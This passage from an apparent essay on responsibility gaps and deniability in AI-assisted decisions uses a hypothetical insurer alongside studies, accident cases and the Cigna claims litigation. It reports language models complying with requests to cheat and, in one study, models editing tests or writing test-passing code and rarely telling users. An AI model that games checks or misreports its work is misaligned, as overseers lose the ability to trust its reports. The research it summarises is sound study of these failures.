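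Jiang and Naumov suggest in a footnote that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. This does not settle who should answer for a refusal by an insurer's AI system, because the insurer runs the system but a developer built it. If responsibility passes to both, the problem is no longer that nobody is responsible, but that responsibility is spread between them.

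The manager who removed human review can also argue that keeping the clinician would not have guaranteed the right decision, because she might have made the same mistake. This is correct on the strict definition, so he is not counterfactually responsible for the refusal. But if a clinician with the full file had made the mistake, she would have been responsible for it. By removing her, he ensured that no person would be, which gives him second-order responsibility.

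### Whether somebody must be a dictator

The simplest way to avoid both gaps and diffusion is to let one person decide everything. Braham and van Hees call such a person a dictator, and proved that a procedure cannot do without one if it must meet two requirements. Every part of an outcome must have someone responsible for it, and everyone responsible for any part must be responsible for the same parts. They call a failure of the second requirement *fragmentation*.

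In one example, a hiring committee splits evenly among Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in Ben's favor. Ben and Alice both study social choice theory, and Charlie does not. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for it hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the department hiring a man, but not for the choice of field.

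Braham and van Hees reject dictatorship because it is often impractical and loses the benefits of wider participation. They reject gaps because these would excuse culpable managers after corporate disasters. That leaves fragmentation, which they accept even though it lets people argue about whose part mattered more. This seems right for the insurer. The engineer can answer for the cutoff, the manager for the savings target and the clinician for the approval, provided somebody has recorded who did what.

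Naumov and Tao reach a similar result with the strict definition. They call a procedure an *elected dictatorship* if, however it unfolds, at some point one person could settle the matter either way. That person may differ from case to case. For yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows the earlier moves, they prove that a procedure has no gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. Their example is a dean who can decide a question herself or send it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. The dean is always responsible because she could have decided either way, while the committee members never are, because none of them can guarantee a result. Rubel and colleagues accuse a department head of laundering her agency by rigging the process, but this dean is responsible even if she rigged nothing.

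In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao study procedures in which people take turns and know all the earlier moves. They prove that any such procedure that avoids diffusion, where more than one person is responsible for an outcome, is an elected dictatorship. With only two participants, one must be a dictator from the start. When Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure. The earlier Articles of Confederation avoided this by having no president. A secret majority vote also avoids diffusion without a dictator, but only because no single voter is responsible for anything.

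The word "dictatorship" makes these results sound worse than they are. An insurer would have an elected dictatorship if one named clinician had the final say on each small claim and the medical director had the final say on each large one. The results also cover every outcome, good or bad. In the pollution table, neither factory could have killed the fish alone, so nobody is responsible for their survival, which Naumov and Tao would count as a gap.

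An insurer has little reason to care who is responsible for a correct payment. If it cares only about wrong refusals, it can avoid responsibility gaps without a dictator by letting either reviewer reverse a refusal. Somebody is then responsible for every wrong refusal that stands, even though neither reviewer can uphold a refusal if the other objects. Jiang and Naumov count only bad outcomes and find many procedures that avoid both gaps and diffusion.

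### Checking a procedure for gaps

If two reviewers each have two options, anyone can check for gaps by going through a table of four combinations. With 30 such participants, the table has more than a billion combinations. An organization would normally write down rules instead of a table, and Jiang and Naumov studied how hard it is to find gaps from the rules alone.

Checking a procedure for gaps means asking whether, for every harmful combination of actions, there was a person with an alternative that would have prevented the harm for every possible response by those who acted later. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is *Π₃-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any question with three such alternating layers ("for every", "there is", "for every"). Checking for diffusion is *Π₂-complete*, with two layers. Surprisingly, checking that a procedure has neither problem is no harder than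 checking for diffusion alone. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast method can solve every problem in either class.

Most organizations can design responsible procedures by picking candidates and testing them, although Jiang and Naumov infer that nobody can. Their result concerns the hardest cases as the number of participants grows, and an insurer with five decision-makers can check every combination. The result matters more for a company that runs dozens of AI agents under complicated permissions. Such a company would do better to name, for each kind of harm, a person who can stop it than to search for gaps in responsibility afterwards.

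### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, consider people and AI systems that continually influence one another. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which either people or AI systems can hold. A legitimate division must satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability.** Only a party whose actions affected the outcome can hold a share.
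- **Foreseeability Bound.** A party's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what that party did and knew.
- **Non-Vacuity.** At least one party holds more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 100 percent.

Their theorem applies only if a feedback loop includes at least one person and one AI system. The insurer's original arrangement has no such loop, because the system recommends and the clinician approves. A loop would form if the system adjusted later recommendations based on her approvals.

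The theorem also depends on two measures of an AI system's autonomy. *Executive autonomy* is the probability that the system acts outside what its supervisor would approve. *Epistemic autonomy* is the fraction of the uncertainty about the system's beliefs that remains when one knows the supervisor's beliefs. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two for each AI system in such a loop and take the lowest product, here called *L*. They argue that no member can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − *L*.

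If the smallest loop has *k* members, their shares can then total at most *k*(1 − *L*). Completeness requires a total of 1, so no legitimate division exists when

*L* > 1 − 1/*k*.

The right-hand side is the Accountability Horizon. Non-Vacuity is not needed for the contradiction.

Suppose the insurer's loop contains only the clinician and the system, so the threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the system's executive autonomy is 0.8 and its epistemic autonomy is 0.75, *L* is 0.6. Each member can then hold at most 40 percent of the responsibility, which leaves 20 percent that nobody can hold. If better explanations reduced the system's epistemic autonomy to 0.5, *L* would fall to 0.4. Each member could then hold up to 60 percent, and the contradiction would disappear. An audit after the refusal would not help, because it would not change what anyone could have foreseen.

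Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples use assumed numbers. In one, a hospital system has an *L* of 0.175, far below its threshold of 0.667. In another, a group of trading systems has an *L* of 0.621 with the same threshold, and raising *L* to 0.700 leaves 10 percent of the responsibility unassigned. They also tested the formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which they describe as a check of the model's internal consistency. Nobody has yet shown where real systems fall relative to the threshold.

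### How far the theorem reaches

The proof covers outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects, which are rare at an insurer. The manager's savings target and the engineer's cutoff influence every recommendation, so both people could bear some responsibility even if neither belongs to the loop. The theorem is therefore a weak excuse for the people who set up the arrangement.

The limit on foresight is also doubtful, because a manager can know a system's error rate without knowing what it "believes". One formula in Tibebu and Shemtaga's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, which can be high no matter how opaque the system is. When that probability is high, their general limit does not follow. The limit is most plausible for rare events that depend on the details of the interaction.

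Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold, but they assume that the members' foresight adds up to at least 100 percent. Even a legitimate division may not put people in charge. If the insurer added a second, equally autonomous AI system to the loop, the threshold would rise to 0.667 while *L* stayed at 0.6, so the theorem would no longer rule out a full division. But the clinician could still hold at most 40 percent, and the two AI systems would have to hold the rest.

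The axioms are open to dispute, especially the Foreseeability Bound. Someone who loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger has a one-in-six chance of killing him. If the stranger dies, few people would say the shooter is only one-sixth responsible. Completeness is questionable too, because two people who plan a murder together can each be fully to blame for it.

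The law often does not require every axiom. For example, the insurer's debt to the patient under her policy does not depend on whether anyone foresaw the refusal. Joint and several liability can make each defendant owe the full amount, so their shares need not add up to 100 percent. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. A court can therefore order the insurer to pay without first dividing the blame among its staff and its software.

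## Giving a machine a goal and leaving the method unsaid

The insurer's manager asked for 8 percent less spending, and the engineer found a cutoff that would produce it. The manager never asked anyone to refuse valid claims. If a court later searched the company's files, it would find a savings target, which is ordinary for a company.

This kind of deniability starts when a principal asks for a result without saying how to reach it. The agent finds that the easiest or only method is wrongful, and uses it. When the harm is discovered, the record shows a lawful goal, and nobody can prove that the principal wanted or expected the method.

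How innocent a goal is depends on what the agent can do to meet it. An employee with the same savings target could bargain with rehabilitation centers over prices or look for duplicate bills. The insurer's system can only recommend paying or refusing, so giving it that target amounts to telling it to refuse more claims. The manager may not have thought of this, or he may have been glad not to have to say it.

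### Experiments with human agents

People gave vague instructions long before AI, as the CIA's cable about Lumumba's "removal" shows. The first relevant experiments involved only human participants, and most were versions of the *dictator game*, in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. Many players share. In 2007 Dana, Weber and Kuang tested why by letting some players avoid learning how their choice would affect the other person. Many chose not to know, and fair behavior declined. Dana and colleagues called this freedom to avoid knowing "moral wiggle room" and concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment, which suggests that people were not just trying to look fair to others.

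People can also benefit from a selfish decision without making it themselves by hiring someone else to decide. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. When agents decided, recipients got significantly less, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals didn't have to ask anyone to be selfish, because they tended to hire the agents who shared least. An insurer could do the same by buying whichever system had refused the most claims elsewhere.

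*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) tested whether delegating a decision protects people from others' anger. Groups of four students in Zurich divided 20 points. The first player could choose a fair division (5 points each) or an unfair one (9 each for himself and the second player, 1 each for the other two). He could also hand the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the other two could spend a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group.

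A first player who chose the unfair division himself lost 4.27 points on average. If he delegated and the second player chose it, he lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. First players seem to have expected this, since 17 percent delegated when nobody could punish them and 56 percent did when somebody could. There were only about 35 first players in each version, but the difference was statistically significant, and delegation was just as common in a version with ten rounds. Delegating also earned the most points, an average of 5.93, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

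Two variants tested how far this protection went. In one, the first player could either choose the fair division or delegate, so delegating meant giving up a guaranteed fair result. His punishment for an unfair outcome was still only 1.53 points, not significantly more than before. In the other, he could delegate only to a computerized die, which had a 40 percent chance of choosing the unfair division. When it did, he lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing that division himself. Delegating thus reduced his punishment even though nobody can sensibly blame a die. An AI may fall between the die and the second player, depending on how observers assign blame.

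### Rules, training data and a dial

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether the form of an instruction affects how many people ask a machine to cheat. They reasoned that people often pass up profitable lies because they don't want to see themselves as liars. Giving a machine only a goal, rather than telling it exactly how to lie, may let them cheat without seeing themselves that way.

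Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported each one, and earned as many cents as the number they reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and a person who reported ten sixes earned 60. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four conditions.

| Condition | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
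| No delegation | Reported the ten rolls in person | About 95% |
| Rules | Told a machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports for a machine to learn from: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, participants in the three machine conditions could do the task themselves instead of delegating it. About half delegated it, and their honesty was nearly the same as in the first experiment.

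The dial controlled a very simple program. Each setting stood for a total between 35 and 60, and the program altered randomly chosen rolls until they added up to that total. A participant who wanted more money never had to say, or even think about, which rolls to falsify.

The participants probably understood what they were asking for. With the dial, misreporting some rolls was the only way to earn more than accurate reports would have paid. For the training data, Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group to predict what a machine trained on each set would do, and the most common answers were right. So the vaguer instructions seem to have encouraged cheating because people could ask for it without saying so explicitly, rather than because they didn't realize they were asking for it.

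Deniability cannot explain all of these results. Honesty fell from 95 percent among people who reported in person to 75 percent among those who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. A person who tells a machine to report every 1 as a 6 cannot deny asking for a lie. Writing one dishonest rule may feel better than telling ten separate lies, or people may feel less involved when a machine does the reporting. The experiments do not settle this, but the further drop from rules to the dial, about 60 points, was three times as large.

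The 15 percent figure may exaggerate how many people meant to cheat, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and moving even one step away from it counted as cheating. People turning the dial at random would have been counted as honest about 14 percent of the time. But they would rarely have chosen full profit, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports in a 2025 summary of the same title that between a third and a half of the cheaters did so. The effect itself looks solid, since the main results also held when the researchers compared the average numbers reported and when they relabeled the dial.

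Köbis and colleagues had also predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions were vaguer, but about half delegated whichever kind of instruction they had to give. Many people used a deniable way to cheat when they were given one, though they did not seek it out. A software company could therefore produce engineered deniability by accident if it replaced a long page of rules with a convenient slider.

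In a supplementary study, participants gave no instructions and chose an agent based on its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, just as Hamman and colleagues' principals preferred selfish ones. They were also more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Asking in plain words

People usually instruct current AI systems in ordinary sentences. In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, one for a human agent and one for an AI, and later stated what they had meant each agent to report. By this measure, about 25 percent of the instructions were requests to cheat, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. The writers did not request significantly more cheating from the AI than from the human agent.

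Köbis and colleagues repeated the study with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 percent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax. This time, participants wanted the AI to declare 82.9 percent of their income on average and the human agent to declare 85.0 percent, a small but significant difference.

It is a little surprising that people did not cheat more when they could write whatever they liked, since a written instruction can be as vague as a dial setting. One reason may be that people have to put even a hint into words, which others can read. When independent readers rated the die-roll instructions, they thought 40 percent asked for at least some cheating, well above the 25 percent implied by the writers' own answers. A judge reading a manager's messages to an AI would likewise have to decide whether they asked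 for misconduct.

The agents differed much more than the requests did. The researchers paid people to act as agents, with a bonus for doing what the principal had wanted. According to the Max Planck Institute, people carried out 42 percent of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll game, while OpenAI's language model GPT-4 carried out 93 percent. In the tax game, people complied with 26 percent and the AI with 61 percent.

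The manuscript by Köbis and colleagues shows that people and AI agents in the tax game were equally likely to declare the full income when told to declare nothing, at 35 percent each. But 39 percent of the human responses declared part of the income, compared with 4 percent of the AI responses. So when the AI agents cheated, they nearly always cheated as much as the principal wanted.

A dishonest principal thus gets more dishonest work from an AI than from a person given the same request. An employee who refuses may also tell someone about the request. But Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence, since software can store every instruction. This gives a careful principal a reason to state only a goal and avoid explicit requests.

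### Which prohibitions worked

Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the cheating. They gave the requests for full cheating to four language models: GPT-4, the newer GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. In the die-roll game, Llama complied with 79 percent of the requests and the others with 98 percent. The researchers then added one of three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a prohibition on misreporting die rolls. They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds a company's standing instructions to a model, or at the end of the user's request.

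The flat prohibition at the end of the user's request worked best in both games. In the die-roll game, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever message it received and wherever the message was placed. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the user's request. Results were better in the tax game, where the milder messages also worked fairly well at the end of the user's request, except with Llama. But in that game, the reminder about the specific form of dishonesty involved had no significant effect when it was in the system prompt.

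A user who wants a machine to cheat is unlikely to forbid cheating. A company could add a prohibition automatically, but it would have to anticipate each kind of cheating and forbid it by name. Writing one general statement about fairness and applying it to everything is much easier. An insurer could put such a statement in its system prompt, show it to a regulator as a sign of good faith, and still get the refusals it wanted.

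The researchers ran these tests in December 2024 and January 2025, and developers have since replaced all four models, so the compliance rates may not describe the models that companies use now.

### When the machine chooses the method

None of these tests exactly matches the insurer's situation. The program behind the dial could do only one thing, and most of the cheating by language models came after someone asked for it. With a more capable system, a principal can set a respectable goal and let the system come up with the wrongful method.

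*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) comes closer to this. Its main experiment gave AI models programming tasks that they could not complete honestly because the test checking the answer was wrong. A model could report the error, or it could cheat by editing the test or writing a solution made to pass it. Pressuring the models raised the odds of cheating by about 76 percent, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect might be close to zero.

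Three models cheated in 264 episodes but clearly explained the problem to the user in only 72 of them, or 27 percent. This low rate of disclosure is the more important result for deniability, because in the other episodes a user who didn't look closely could believe the work was done and later say truthfully that nobody had mentioned any cheating. Asking a model beforehand whether it would take shortcuts may not help much, since the models' answers were only weakly related to how often they cheated. That comparison covered just five models.

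### Why people hand moral choices to an AI

A principal may also want to give up a decision because making it is unpleasant. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) gave participants $10 to divide with a recipient and let them involve ChatGPT, which carried out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment much longer, but about 35 percent of participants did so, and they gave away significantly less. Participants who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were more likely to use it.

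Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and those who generally cared more about others were more likely to do so than selfish participants. Tontrup and Sprigman infer that these people had the most guilt to avoid. They also ran a version with an ordinary computer program in place of ChatGPT, to separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from the effect of keeping the recipient at a distance.

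Hüholt and Szech (2026) removed the selfish motive in *Trusting machines with morality*. Across two experiments with 5,639 people, participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The choice did not affect their pay. Some could delegate the choice to an AI, others to another participant. In the first experiment, 17 percent delegated to the AI and 7 percent to a person. In the second, the figures were 28 and 18 percent.

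In the second experiment, the donation was sometimes real and sometimes hypothetical. When it was real, more people delegated to the AI (30 percent versus 26) and fewer delegated to a person (16 percent versus 21). Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its ability to make such decisions slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 versus 2.63 on a five-point scale). Those who could delegate to a person showed no such change. Nobody had learned anything about how the AI worked, so Hüholt and Szech conclude that people adjusted their opinion of it to justify handing over the choice.

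The adjustment was small, and nobody in these experiments did anything wrong, since both donations went to good charities. But it suggests how people can come to believe their own denials. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would make a better decision, while only 4 percent said this about another person. The insurer's manager might likewise persuade himself that the system judges claims better than clinicians do, and honestly say so in court. The insurer could still be engaged in agency laundering, which, as Rubel and colleagues define it, does not require an intention to deceive.

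### From die rolls to companies

Lawsuits and investigations show that using systems with profit goals can lead to legal trouble. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, over what it called an algorithmic pricing scheme. Such cases do not reveal whether anyone chose a vague goal to avoid asking for something illegal. Experiments are better for studying that question because researchers can give similar people different ways of instructing a machine and compare how the people behave, whereas managers who set vague targets in a company may have been less honest to begin with.

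Köbis and colleagues cite research in which behavior in the die-roll game predicted fare-dodging on public transportation and deceptive sales practices. But their percentages should not be applied to managers. A participant could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, did not know anyone who would suffer, and faced no auditor. Managers may stand to gain large bonuses but could also lose their careers, and it is hard to say which matters more.

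In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the threat of punishment raised the share of fair outcomes from 20 to 61 percent but also tripled the share of people who delegated. Stricter enforcement against companies might similarly prevent some wrongdoing but lead managers to put less in writing.

Delegating to machines does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that it made people more cooperative in a game where members of a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Contributing in that game also protects the contributor. An insurer's savings target is more like the die-roll game, because the insurer gains when a claim is wrongly refused and someone else bears the loss.

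The games also had one principal and one agent, while at the insurer the manager gave the target to the engineer, who put it into the system. Each extra person makes it easier for the original request to lose its meaning, but that person might also object. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study teams or collusion.

Finally, a savings target is more ambiguous than a dial. Anyone who turned the dial toward profit was asking for false reports, but a manager who wants to spend 8 percent less may only want cheaper contracts. This makes his denial easier to believe and more likely to be true. A dishonest manager could write the same target as an honest one, but the honest one would probably want to know where the savings had come from once they arrived.

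## Human reviewers who sign without being able to check

An insurance manager who never asks where the savings came from can still point out that a clinician approved every refusal. Her approval protects patients only if she could have caught the mistakes. Otherwise, it mainly gives everyone else at the insurer someone to blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator in an automated system can take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen by accident or on purpose, and even to operators who made real mistakes. She named the idea after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

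One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down on March 28, 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, so more water drained away. The operators had no instrument that showed directly how much water was left, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that the system had too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. For more than 16 hours the reactor had too little cooling, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

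The operators turned a small accident into a large one, but the pipe had been clogging for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to fix it. Workers had also been following orders to test valves in a way that cut corners and saved money. Less than two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it primarily on "human error". Elish observes that this phrase generally refers to a system's operators and not its designers. A presidential commission found systemic causes but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

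Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and two fairly junior pilots had to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to point the nose down. At one point, one pilot pushed his stick forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The wings eventually met the air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

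Elish accepts that these pilots, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, had enough information to recover. The crew lacked practice, because the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated Airbuses. French investigators cited poor training and confusing feedback from the aircraft as well as the crew's responses, but American news reports concentrated on the crew. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

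The rules for certifying autopilots made it even easier to blame the crew. Under American rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The rules do not cover failures in how pilots and software work together. The autopilot had not failed under these rules, so only the pilots could have. An insurer does something similar if it counts a refusal as properly decided whenever a clinician has approved it, because any wrong refusal is then the clinician's mistake by definition.

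A company can also require human approval where there was none. In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers approve each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. The click proves little about whether the driver looked, but it formally makes the lane change the driver's decision.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Newspapers blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced them to the software. She expects moral crumple zones to form mostly right after an accident is publicized. If she is right, the insurer's clinician is most likely to be blamed in the first days after a newspaper reports the stroke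 patient's case. But Elish studied how people described a few famous accidents that she selected, so her paper cannot show how common the pattern is, and experiments on blame are a better test of that.

### The Uber death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed her looking down until just before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

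The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. It had also recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

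| | Safety driver | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident investigators** | Her failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone, was the probable cause | Poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and a lack of safeguards against inattention contributed |
| **Criminal law** | A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years of supervised probation | A county attorney found no basis for criminal liability in 2019 |
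| **Civil law** | Bore none of the cost of the settlement | Settled with relatives of the victim soon after the crash |

Vasquez is less sympathetic than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she could have seen the road, and looking at a phone while supervising a test car is a serious fault. But Uber had asked one person to watch for hours when she seldom had to intervene, and decades of research had found that people do this badly. The investigators treated both her failure and Uber's as causes of the death, but only Vasquez got a criminal record.

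The insurer's clinician has a better excuse than Vasquez, because she could not find the hospital's letter on her screen however carefully she looked. Even if the insurer added the letter, she would need time to read it.

### When decisions arrive faster than anyone can check them

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe this problem in software companies, where AI agents write code, automated tests check it and a human engineer approves it. They say a *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision is made and nobody has both authority over it and the capacity to judge it. Naumov and Tao also made knowledge a condition of responsibility, but Romanchuk and Bondar explain how reviewers lose this knowledge as their workload grows.

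Their model compares *G*, the number of decisions that arrive in a given period, with *H*, the number one person can properly check in that period. Suppose the insurer's clinician works 480 minutes a day and needs 12 minutes to check a case properly, because she has to open the file, find the relevant letters and compare them with the policy. Then *H* is 480 ÷ 12, or 40 cases a day.

| Cases per day (*G*) | Minutes available for each | Clinicians needed to check every case |
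|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 1 |
| 80 | 6 | 2 |
| 400 | 1.2 | 10 |

With 400 cases and no colleagues, she can give each case a tenth of the time it needs. She could instead check 40 cases properly and approve the other 360 unread. If 20 of the day's refusals are wrong and she picks her 40 at random, she will check only two of those 20 on average. Either way she signs 400 times, and the insurer's log records every approval the same way, whether or not she checked the case.

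Romanchuk and Bondar believe that beyond some ratio of *G* to *H*, checking stops working as a basis for decisions. This seems too strong, because a clinician who picks 40 cases to check will still stop some wrong refusals. But their main point, that she cannot understand most of what she approves, does not depend on a sudden collapse.

An insurer that discovers wrong refusals may respond by adding automated checks. Suppose the clinician's screen now shows ten green ticks for things like a valid policy number and a recognized diagnosis code, but none of the checks covers the hospital's letter. With 1.2 minutes per case, she will probably look at the ticks instead of opening the file, which takes much longer. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this eventually lowers *H* itself. Reviewers get used to approving based on the ticks, and the organization arranges their work around the ticks until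 opening a file becomes unusual. When a refusal turns out to be wrong, the clinician can point to the ticks, and the engineers who wrote the checks can show that every check worked as intended.

Automated checks can also help. A program may catch errors that a tired clinician would miss, and patients may be better off even if she understands less of what she signs. It might also do half her work, cutting a proper check to 6 minutes and raising *H* to 80, still far below 400. Romanchuk and Bondar offer an argument but no measurements. Their examples are schematic, and they say the argument does not depend on knowing where the threshold lies. So it remains unknown how often extra checks make review worse in practice.

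Whoever decided to send one clinician 400 cases a day can still be to blame for that decision, because dividing her working day by 400 would have shown that she could not check them. This person could have capped the number of cases or made someone responsible for the whole batch. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest both measures.

### Cigna's refusals in bulk

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, in a March 2023 investigation for the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, compared with the invented clinician's 1.2 minutes. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022. One doctor refused roughly 60,000 in a single month.

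In this process, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), software compares the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable, and doctors sign off on the mismatches in batches. The comparison doesn't require machine learning. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, an article in the trade publication Becker's, quotes a former Cigna doctor who described the process as "click and submit" and said that 50 refusals took ten seconds. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 60,000 hours at 12 minutes each.

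Many of these claims may not have needed 12 minutes. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor might not have to open the file to see that the diagnosis on the claim isn't on the list. But then the list determines the outcome, and the doctor's signature adds little except evidence of a medical review, which many American states require before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

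Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors refused claims without examining them. But a former official who helped design the process said the team had thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone" and had asked the company's lawyers, who approved it. If that account is accurate, Cigna cannot easily call the speed of the reviews an oversight.

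In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California, alleging that it had broken a state law requiring each claim to be examined individually. Cigna called the suit baseless. It said that only a small subset of services go through PxDx and that the plaintiffs' claims had not, Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. The judge later accepted that PxDx had not processed the claims of three plaintiffs and held that those three lacked standing to argue that it had refused their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Such cases are hard for patients to prove because they don't normally see how an insurer handled their claims.

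In March 2025 the judge dismissed the claims for denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, and let other parts of the case continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Another plaintiff left the case on August 12, 2026, under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that preserved the claims of the two who remained. By August 24, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The filing proposed October 29, 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent other patients. The lawyers are sharing witnesses with a similar class action in Connecticut. The court had already scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027, so neither side's account of what the doctors did had yet been tested at trial.

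### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Cigna's doctors had the authority to pay a claim, but some workers have to justify automated decisions that they can neither understand nor change. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers who use AI systems. Six were doctors who still made the final decision. Five worked in management or in jobs where software assigned the tasks. The other five worked in banking, where software approved or refused loans and they told customers the result.

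One banker explained that the system refuses the loan, but customers are "not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me". A loan officer remembered two friends in very similar situations. The system approved a loan for one and refused the other, and he could only apologize. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical bills or natural disasters. The managers thought the system had missed these circumstances, but they had little opportunity to add them.

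Lee and colleagues call such a worker the *explainer-of-record*, and the general problem an *accountability-authority asymmetry*, in which workers answer for decisions they no longer make. Letting workers keep formal authority does not entirely solve the problem. A recruiting director in the study could reject the AI's recommendations, but said that anyone who disagreed with one had to explain why to the team, while agreeing required no explanation. The insurer's clinician would face the same pressure if she had to write a justification for every claim she paid but could refuse one with a click.

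Organizations can leave room for exceptions. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, interviewed bank staff about lending. One adviser had assumed that the bank could not offer a mortgage to a couple on parental leave, but a caseworker found their situation understandable and told him to process the application by hand.

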